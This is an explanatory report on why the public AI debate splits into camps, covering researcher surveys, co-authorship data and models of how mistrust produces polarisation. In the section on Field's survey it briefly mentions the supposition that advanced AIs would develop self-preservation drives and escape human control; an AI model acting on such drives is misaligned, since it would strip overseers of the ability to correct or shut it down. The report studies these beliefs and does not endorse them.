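# Why online debates about AI split into camps, and what tone has to do with it

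## Who are the camps in the AI debate?

The debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public argument over how capable AI systems are, how capable they will become and how much harm they may do. AI researchers and software engineers carry on most of it online, on the social networks X and Bluesky, in newsletters, and on forums such as LessWrong. Investors, executives and politicians also take part. A few enthusiasts were having the argument in the 1990s, but it reached the general public only after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Many participants have since sorted into camps.

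A camp is a group whose members share a view of AI, recognise each other by it, and trust each other's evidence more than they trust an outsider's. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to the subject, adds that members feel some camaraderie and have institutions in common, such as annual events, funders or a corner of social media. (Justen discloses an interest: the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, also funds the journalism centre where Justen works.)

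Two kinds of claim run through everything these people argue about, and they are easy to confuse. A capability claim is about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. A risk claim is about how likely AI is to cause a given harm, which may be anything from unfair hiring to human extinction. For the worst harms people often give a number, their "p(doom)": the probability they put on AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A view on capability does not settle a view on risk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models, made this point in March 2023. Superintelligence may or may not be close, wrote Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, and there is a lot to worry about either way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.)

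### The four camps

People in the catastrophe camp think that companies are on course to build AI smarter than any human, and that nobody knows how to "align" such a system (make it reliably act in human interests). They argue that people could not stop it if it acted against those interests. Kaste (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, adds that the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder to work out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made today's systems possible, also agree, but with less certainty.

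Members of the camp disagree with each other, most of all about the AI company Anthropic. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the factions by the news agency AFP, presents Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the leading person in the industry warning about AI, and reports that critics call him a hypocrite for building the technology he warns about. Many of Yudkowsky's allies say the same, according to Justen. Others in the camp think a cautious company at the frontier can do research that nobody else can, shame its rivals into better standards, and raise the alarm if something goes wrong.

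Accelerationists want AI sooner. They point to the lives that better medicine would save and say that every year of delay does harm. They also suspect that safety rules would give governments dangerous powers and protect big companies from small ones. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is their best-known spokesman. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, makes the case for small firms. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, is also in this camp.

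Capability sceptics think the industry oversells its products. Benjamin Riley, an education writer and a sceptic himself, sorted them into nine kinds in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024). The scientists on his list, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, held that the language models of the time were good at matching patterns and much weaker at reasoning, abstraction and unfamiliar problems. Many of them thought AGI was achievable, but not by giving the same kind of model more data and computing power. Riley was answering the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had divided sceptics into those who find AI real and dangerous and those who think it "is fake and it sucks". Riley thought only one of his nine kinds, a group of combative commentators that includes the journalist Ed Zitron, came close to the second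 description.

The present-harms camp holds that AI is already doing damage, mostly to people with little power. Its members study facial recognition that works worse on dark skin, sentencing software with a racial bias, and the low-paid workers who label data, and they hold the companies responsible. Prominent members include Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and the linguist Emily Bender. The camp overlaps with the capability sceptics, since Bender and others also think the industry's promises are hype, and a badly made hiring tool can do harm because it is worse than its seller claims. But a person can hold either position without the other.

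Some well-known positions have no camp behind them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, the car and the internet. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) presents this view as an answer to both accelerationists and catastrophists. Their essay has many readers, but Justen leaves their view off the list of tribes because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it.

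Programmers are also split, between adopters, who hand much of their coding to AI tools and treat skill with them as part of the job, and refusers, who will not use them. Some refusers think the code is poor, some object to how companies gathered the training data, and some don't trust the people selling the tools. *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* (Diehl) gives the last reason, attributing the hostility to "a well-earned distrust" that the industry brought on itself. Whether programmers use AI tools is a poor guide to their views on extinction. The programmer Simon Willison writes constantly about using language models, yet he accepted a place on Riley's list among the "technical" sceptics, who study how the tools work and enjoy finding where they break (Willison, 2024).

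### Names and insults

"Doomer" is an insult. Qureshi, introducing a podcast episode about Silicon Valley's culture, calls it the lowest-status label there, the name for a pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. People who fear catastrophe have looked for a better name, without much success. In one online discussion, *What's in a name*, participants considered "AI prepper" but could not agree on whether it was an improvement. "Booster" is milder, but it makes a believer sound like a salesman. Some accelerationists chose that name themselves. "Luddite" is usually an insult, though a few critics of the industry now proudly call themselves Luddites.

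"Sceptic" has two meanings, though neither is an insult. *AI skepticism*, a topic page on the effective altruists' EA Forum, defines it as doubt about the arguments for catastrophic risk. Riley's sceptics mostly doubt the industry and its products, so Andreessen is a sceptic by the forum's definition but not by Riley's. The meaning of "safety" has also changed. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, it once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each speaker defines differently.

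The rest of this report uses the plain names above for the four groups: the catastrophe camp, accelerationists, capability sceptics and the present-harms camp. It uses "doomer" and "booster" only when reporting other people's use of those words.

### Why the debate has three sides

Newcomers tend to look for two sides and then find that the alliances keep changing. A 2023 LessWrong post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, offers an explanation. It combines the capability sceptics and the present-harms camp as "realists", which leaves three groups. According to the post, two of the three agree against the third on almost every large issue.

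The catastrophe camp and the realists agree that AI is dangerous enough to need rules now, and both accuse the accelerationists of playing the dangers down. Yudkowsky and Gebru would both say that too little regulation is a greater threat than too much, while Andreessen would say the opposite. But the alliance is weak because the two camps worry about different dangers. The post's test case is the European Union's AI Act. A realist can welcome it as a start on problems such as invasion of privacy, while someone who expects extinction sees lawmakers working on easier problems instead of the most important one.

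The realists side with the accelerationists, against the catastrophe camp, on whether people should be worrying about extinction. They did so in 2023 at a Munk Debate, one of a Canadian series of public debates. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Mitchell opposed them alongside Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun made the accelerationist case that AI would do enormous good and that its dangers were engineering problems which engineers would solve. Mitchell, arguing as a realist, doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and thought lost jobs and disinformation more pressing. The post remarks that both cases were strong but hard to fit together.

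The remaining pair, the catastrophe camp and the accelerationists, both believe something like AGI is likely within a few years, and think the realists are refusing to see this. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter with little sympathy for critics of AI, also observes, from the accelerationists' side, that safety advocates agree with accelerationists about how powerful AI is but disagree about what follows from that.

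The post also describes a peculiar kind of argument that these shifting alliances produce. Two experts agree that the public underestimates the risks of AI. One then says that the ship is heading for an iceberg, so it is pointless to argue about how the third-class passengers are treated. The other replies that the iceberg is science fiction and the passengers are real. Soon each accuses the other of wasting everyone's time, and the audience, which had been told that both were worried about AI, gives up.

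The scheme sorts positions better than people, as its author conceded when readers objected. One reader proposed separate scales for how dangerous AI is, how far it will concentrate power, and how hard the danger is to avert. Bengio scores high on the first two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, roughly agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger but disagrees about how hard it is to avert, which is how he can warn of disaster and still build the technology. LeCun is even harder to place. The post lists him as a booster, but he differs from that camp on AI's capabilities, and Riley places him close to the sceptics because of his low opinion of language models.

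### How the camps formed

Justen traces both the catastrophe camp and the accelerationists to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s for people who hoped that technology would free humans from their biological limits. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became a prominent voice on it. Other members included Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later the author of *Superintelligence*. Almost everyone on the list wanted technology to advance faster. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence begins to advance rapidly, was "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. He still helped speed up AI development by introducing DeepMind's founders in 2010 to the investor Peter Thiel, who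 invested within weeks.

Yudkowsky's blog grew into LessWrong, the home of the "rationalists", who try to reason without the usual human biases and took AGI seriously when few others did. Effective altruism, a movement about how to do the most good with given resources, began among Oxford philosophers and came to the subject more slowly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official priority four years later and has since spent more than $530 million on it.

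The present-harms camp began in academic work on bias and fairness in the mid-2010s and inside AI companies. Google dismissed Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in 2020. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, says Google dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. He calls her camp "reformers" and largely takes its side. Over the next three years the two camps, which had barely dealt with each other, realized they were competing for the same attention and money. The quarrel peaked in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers on present harms attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already hurting people.

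Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected what each side had said about the other. The ethics side called the safety side a cloistered, privileged group that put numbers on extinction without evidence and drew money away from real suffering. The safety side answered that its critics offered insults instead of arguments and were rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes. They also found that both sides doubt that the companies will act responsibly, want regulation, and support many of the same policies. The deepest disagreement they found was over how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

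Political scientists have words for the two things going on here. Polarisation is a state in which groups stably hold opposed beliefs although all of them can see the same evidence. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other group, and it can grow while beliefs stay where they are. A dispute over the odds of losing control of AI belongs to polarisation. The suspicion that people who worry about extinction do so because they are too privileged to suffer anything else is affective, and a shared list of policies does nothing to remove it. (How far apart the camps are on either count is a matter for surveys.)

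The same collection of complaints shows the difference between blunt criticism and incivility, which means insults, mockery or contempt aimed at a person or group. Saying that somebody's estimate of the probability of extinction has no evidence behind it is blunt criticism of a claim, while calling a group's concern a fetish is uncivil. Some remarks are hard to place. "Spicy autocorrect", a favourite put-down of language models, mocks software, but someone who has spent ten years warning about that software may well feel mocked too.

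The accelerationists, meanwhile, formed a movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". It started on what is now X in late 2022, around a then-anonymous account, BasedBeffJezos, that spoke of following the "will of the universe" towards greater intelligence. Andreessen and Tan spread a less cosmic version. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Fortune, June 2023) counted at least three extremes. Fewer people use the e/acc name today, but the investors and officials around Donald Trump's White House, whom Justen calls the Tech Right, have taken on much of its outlook. In July 2025 the Tech Right tried to stop states from regulating AI. The nationalist Steve Bannon and the socialist Bernie Sanders both opposed the measure, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

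In September 2026 someone who had worked at Anthropic for four months warned that AI could end humanity, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the warning had 142 million views on X alone. Within days news organisations were publishing guides to the factions. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Amodei with Huang, who calls the extinction warnings nonsense. AFP's guide, carried by eNCA, listed doomers, accelerationists and a "cautious middle" made up of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three years earlier, the third camp in the LessWrong post had been the realists, and Schneier's had been "warriors", who talk about China and national security. AFP's guide leaves out the present-harms camp and does not mention Gebru, Bender or Mitchell. A reader who relied on it would think that nearly everyone in the debate believes AI is immensely powerful. Eleven days later,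 in the NPR guide *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) rejected the idea of two opposing sides, and the picture at the top shows Gebru alongside Amodei, Hinton and Bannon.

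## How far apart are the camps, and do they differ over facts or values?

Public estimates of p(doom) cover almost the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Famous people are a poor sample, though, because people seldom become famous for moderate opinions. Surveys of ordinary AI researchers better show the spread of opinion, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

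### One profession, two results

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2023 it asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Other respondents saw different wordings. Across all the wordings, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

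The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Scott Alexander, a blogger who shares the catastrophe camp's worries, reports these figures in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) to argue that experts outside the AI companies are as concerned as those inside.

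A team at University College London (UCL) got what looks like the opposite result. They asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this a corrective to media hype about extinction.

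Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction and be nearly certain that criminals will use it for fraud next year. If AI Impacts asks her for a probability, she joins the half who gave 10% or more. If the UCL team asks what worries her most, she may well say fraud. Out of 100 researchers, 52 could give extinction at least a 10% chance while only three name it as their main worry. A probability question also brings extinction to mind, while people answering an open question name whatever occurs to them first. The difference in wording could produce the gap on its own, though differences between the two samples may also explain some of it.

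So the UCL result can't show that researchers think extinction is unlikely, and the AI Impacts result can't show that they think it is the most urgent problem.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team divided the categories. The team separately counted answers about aligning or controlling AI (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and people losing their agency to automation (1.0%). Together, the four categories come to at most 10.4%, about level with malicious use, though the true total would be somewhat lower because one answer could fall into several categories. A fair comparison would also combine categories on the other side, and Karanam found that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

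Survey answers depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. When researchers put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a public Harvard event about extinction, the median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. This audience was even more pessimistic than the leaders of the AI safety movement, whose median at a summit in early 2026 was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

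The camps also argue about the AI Impacts survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the survey alongside effective altruism and reported the common complaint that the movement distracts from present harms. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader answers that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In a survey of AI researchers covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that companies and laboratories should not develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29% said they should. About half (51%) thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. Two later sources also show support for caution. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international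 work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. That November, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. These results can't show a trend because the questions differ too much, and the petition counts only people who agreed with it.

### Tools and agents

Field wanted to know which beliefs lie behind high or low estimates of the risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

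Beliefs tended to cluster into two views, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who held the second view expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who leaned towards the first view also wanted AGI sooner.

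These are clusters of beliefs, and they don't show that respondents formed two separate groups. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, both fairly close to the neutral 3. Only the roughly ten AI safety researchers were far from neutral, at 1.57. Many people also held beliefs from both clusters. While 78% of respondents (77% in the detailed results) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to about 120%, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can, without contradiction, think a danger deserves serious work and find the public warnings exaggerated.

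Field also asked how well people knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the argument that an advanced AI would pursue certain sub-goals, such as keeping itself running, whatever its main goal was. In the detailed figures, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The paper's summary misstates this result by saying that only 21% had heard of the idea.

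The people who knew least about ideas such as instrumental convergence were also the least worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, so knowledge of the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

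Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people who are already worried could easily be the ones who choose to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship in the subject, know the vocabulary because it is their job, and probably chose the job because they were worried. A few such people can create a correlation in a small sample. Knowing the term is also different from accepting the idea, since 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation but far fewer were familiar with the name for the argument. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

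Field ran an experiment to test whether reading a short passage would change people's views. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and were by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of them changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the main obstacle, since a clear explanation from Russell ought to have helped if it were. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past that stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

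### Who works with whom

Besides surveying people's beliefs, researchers can measure the distance between camps by checking whether their members work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) did this for the academic side of the catastrophe and present-harms camps in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled each by its keywords. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, keeping only authors with at least two papers.

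They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, a tendency network researchers call "homophily". If two groups of these sizes had picked co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50%, so the division is real. It isn't necessarily hostile, because people write papers with colleagues who share their methods and go to the same conferences. Two subfields that got on well might look much the same.

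Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the two sides are fragile. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors carried 88.1% of these chains. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people connecting everybody else. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is better evidence of a gap.

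Of the 4,564 authors in their data with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, with keywords from both fields, which doesn't fit the picture of two closed camps. Their homophily figures are exactly consistent with a calculation that had only two groups, so it seems that they either left these people out or assigned them to a side. The mixed label is generous, since a single keyword from the other list is enough to qualify. Even so, sorting everyone into safety or ethics poorly describes about half of the field's regular authors.

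Something similar is true of LessWrong. An analysis of 884 posts on AI risk and alignment, from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, found that most contributors wrote about the whole range of risks, from abstract scenarios, such as a superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips, to immediate ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. After ChatGPT came out, the forum as a whole moved towards the immediate risks without splitting into factions. However, this is evidence about only one camp. The immediate risks it discussed were mostly misuse by bad actors, rather than the biased software and underpaid labour that concern Timnit Gebru and her allies.

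Researchers found that technical forums on Reddit were more divided over AI than general ones. Their data covers only the months after ChatGPT's launch, so it is weak evidence of how divided those forums are now.

### What the disagreements are about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether optimists and pessimists about AI differ over facts, predictions or values. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading figures in AI. They had two language models break down each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third reconcile the results. They sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions. Then they paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic, including people who had never met, and looked for premises that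 could not both be true.

They were most interested in "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain if the two people settled everything else. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. One root of their dispute is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on that. Another root is whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure by a bad one.

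Koçak and colleagues studied three topics in detail: extinction, jobs, and the effect of AI on human relationships. The table shows the percentage of disagreements of each kind. Most of the others were about definitions.

| Kind of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Forecasts | 25.7 | 47.8 | 10.7 |
| Current facts | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
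| Values | 11.1 | 6.7 | 33.4 |

On extinction, about two-thirds of the disagreements concern how AI works or what it will do. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments but only 19.0% of the disagreements, so the two sides cite facts all the time and mostly accept each other's. Values matter more in arguments about relationships, where people may agree that a chatbot reduces loneliness and disagree about whether its company is worth having. (That sample was small, and the higher share for values could be chance.)

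Many disputes are about both facts and values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman expects a richer and better society and sees no cause for concern, while Dalio sees an emergency that needs a serious plan. Koçak and colleagues found four sources of disagreement. Two are about cause and effect: whether the gains will be widely shared or go to a few, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. The other two are about values: whether the change is desirable despite the damage to social stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts.

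Economic data could settle the first two. If it showed that most displaced workers found equally good jobs within five years, Dalio would have to give up a good part of his forecast. He could still say that five bad years for millions of people are too much harm to accept, and employment figures could not prove him wrong about that.

These percentages are uncertain, partly because speakers often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements and may have missed others. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check covered only the extraction, and the models also sorted the disagreements into kinds. Some pairs, such as Dalio and Altman, spoke years apart, so some apparent disagreement may reflect differences in what people knew at the time. Still, a months-long exercise in which opposing experts worked face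 to face also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

A larger problem with the method is that it compares people who are talking about the same topic, whereas the catastrophe and present-harms camps often argue about which topic deserves attention. Two researchers could agree on every forecast and still disagree about who should get next year's grant, because one gives more weight to preventing an unlikely disaster and the other to helping people now. People who object to AI on moral grounds, however well it works, are also hard to fit into a comparison of optimists and pessimists. The UCL team's open question comes closer to measuring these priorities, and the answers were so scattered that no single worry reached 11%.

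## Why does shared evidence fail to bring the camps together?

Disagreements over forecasts and causes have lasted, although they should shrink as results come in. People in every camp can read the same papers and try the same AI models, and the optimists and pessimists in Koçak and colleagues' podcasts mostly accepted each other's facts about extinction. One possible reason the disagreements last is source discounting, which means giving evidence less weight because of who reports it. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated scientists who discount evidence this way but are honest, share the same aims and see all of each other's data. These scientists can still split into two groups that never agree.

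### Honest testers

Each scientist in the simulation repeatedly chooses between two actions, like a doctor choosing between an old drug and a new one. The scientists all know that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random belief, which is the probability she gives to B being better.

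In each round, every scientist takes the action she thinks is better a fixed number of times and truthfully reports the results to the others. They all revise their beliefs before the next round. Only the scientists who favour B produce information, because another trial of A teaches nobody anything. Programmers are in a similar position with AI coding tools. Those who expect the tools to be useless don't try them, so most of what they hear about the tools comes from people who already like them.

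If the scientists trust everyone's results equally, every run ends in consensus, usually on B. But sometimes early bad luck with B pushes everyone's belief below 0.5, so nobody tries B again and the group stays wrong for good.

O'Connor and Weatherall then made each scientist trust a report less the further the reporter's belief was from her own. They reasoned that a scientist needs some way to judge whether a colleague has been getting things right, and her own beliefs are her clearest guide. She discounts results from a colleague who disagrees with her even when those results support her own view, which differs from confirmation bias, where people welcome the results they like.

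### The arithmetic of mistrust

Bayes' rule tells people how to revise a belief when they are certain of the new evidence. Jeffrey conditionalisation, devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, extends it to evidence they are unsure about. The listener works out what she would believe if the reported result were real and what she would believe if it were not. She then averages the two according to how far she believes the report:

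new P(H) = P(H if E) × new P(E) + P(H if not E) × (1 − new P(E))

H is the hypothesis (here, that B is better) and E is the reported result. How far she believes the report depends on who made it:

new P(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − old P(E))

Here d is the distance between the two people's beliefs in H, m is the strength of mistrust, and old P(E) is the probability she gave the result before hearing the report. The "min" caps d × m at 1. If the speaker shares her belief exactly, d is 0 and she accepts the report as certain. If d × m is 1 or more, new P(E) equals old P(E), so she ignores the report.

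Take a listener who gives H a probability of 0.2. Someone reports a result that has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. Beforehand, she would have given that result a probability of 0.36 (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3). If she were certain the result was real, she would raise her belief in H to 0.12/0.36, or 0.33. If she were certain it was not, she would lower it to 0.08/0.64, or 0.125. Her actual belief afterwards depends on the speaker and on m:

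| Speaker's belief in H | m | d × m | New P(E) | Listener's new belief in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 (full trust) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 (counts as 1) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The listener makes 1 − d × m of the move she would have made with full trust, or none of it if d × m is above 1. When the speaker is at 0.8 and m is 1, she makes 40% of the move. When m is 2, she doesn't move at all, and a stronger result wouldn't help, because the fraction she moves depends only on who is speaking.

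O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version without the cap, in which a listener suspects that a speaker whose belief is very far from hers is trying to mislead her. When m is 2, the listener at 0.2 would lower her belief to 0.17 after hearing from the speaker at 0.8. They compare this to a finding that some conservatives grow more sceptical about climate change after learning that scientists agree on it.

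### From mistrust to a permanent split

A split can begin even when the same evidence moves two people in the same direction. In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, one scientist's belief in B is 0.6 and another's is 0.3. The first tries B ten times and it works seven times. Her belief rises to 0.88, while the second scientist, who partly discounts the report, rises to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43. With m at 2, which reproduces these figures, the second scientist makes 40% of the change that full trust would produce in this round, and would make only about 14% in the next, even though the first scientist now has better grounds for her view.

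They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 scientists and values of m up to 3. Of the runs with discounting, half ended in a permanent split, 40% in agreement on B and 10% in agreement on A. They warn against taking these shares too seriously, since other settings would give different ones. They also used a loose definition of polarisation, which included runs where a single scientist disagreed with all the rest.

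Whether the group can split permanently depends on m, the strength of mistrust. When m is 1, even colleagues with the most distant beliefs keep a little influence, so the group always agrees in the end, though it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. Permanent splits become possible just above 1. At m = 1.1, a scientist whose belief is 0.04 completely ignores a colleague at 0.99. As m rises further, splits become more common and more scientists end up with the false belief. With enough mistrust, nearly every run splits, even when B is obviously better. Every scientist sees every result, so information bubbles can't explain these splits.

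### The Lyme wars

O'Connor and Weatherall had a real case in mind, Lyme disease. Allen Steere, a rheumatologist, identified it in the mid-1970s among people in Connecticut who had joint pain, extreme fatigue and "brain fog". Researchers traced it to a bacterium that ticks carry and antibiotics can kill. In the early 1990s Steere began to worry that doctors were diagnosing Lyme disease in anyone with similar symptoms and prescribing antibiotics to people who didn't need them. Angry patients sent him death threats.

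Doctors disagree about whether Lyme infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, and whether a long course helps. "Lyme-literate" doctors, who say yes to both, point to their own patients and to studies in which treated macaques still tested positive. Most physicians think these patients have lasting damage from an old infection, or some other illness, and cite randomised trials in which long courses did no good. Both groups appear to want the patients to get better and can read the same studies. But the majority regard the Lyme-literate doctors as quacks, and the Lyme-literate doctors think industry has influenced Steere and his collaborators. Neither group gives much weight to the other's results.

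This case illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because O'Connor and Weatherall did not measure how quickly doctors' trust falls as their beliefs diverge. Their simulated scientists also all produce equally good data, which Lyme researchers do not. A randomised trial is better evidence than a doctor's impression of her own patients, so some apparent mistrust of people may be a sound preference for one kind of evidence.

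### How a camp acquires a package of views

The AI camps disagree about many questions, and a person's view on one often predicts her view on another. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor extended their model to explain this. The simulated people now investigate several questions and distrust evidence from anyone whose beliefs are unlike their own, so somebody who disagrees with a listener about one question loses credibility with that listener on the others. The group splits into factions, and a person's answer to one question comes to predict her answers to the others, even though the questions are unrelated.

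A LessWrong writer rebuilt a simpler version of the paper's model and described the results in *Comment on Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*. In the run shown there, 200 simulated people worked on three questions for 20 rounds. When they trusted each other, they quickly got all three right. With mistrust, some still got all three right, and the rest formed factions that were each wrong about something.

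A programmer might ignore a LessWrong regular's report that an AI agent did a week of their work overnight because she thinks talk of extinction is silly. She would be rejecting a claim about what AI can do because she disagrees with a claim about its risks. If she does this often enough, she will doubt both AI's abilities and its dangers, and the people she still trusts will mostly agree with her on both.

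Views can also go together for logical reasons. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly has reason to expect both more lost jobs and more danger, even without mistrust. The model is most useful for explaining sets of views that have little to do with each other. For instance, whether AI tools write good code has no bearing on whether companies collected their training data fairly, but a programmer who refuses to use the tools may feel strongly about both.

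### When discounting is reasonable

Some sources really are worse than others. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking, and used it to spread selected and misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a simulation by Holman and Bruner in which one scientist plays a similar role, testing only the worse option, getting inflated results and never changing position. This scientist misleads the others, who do better once they can learn to ignore the misleading results.

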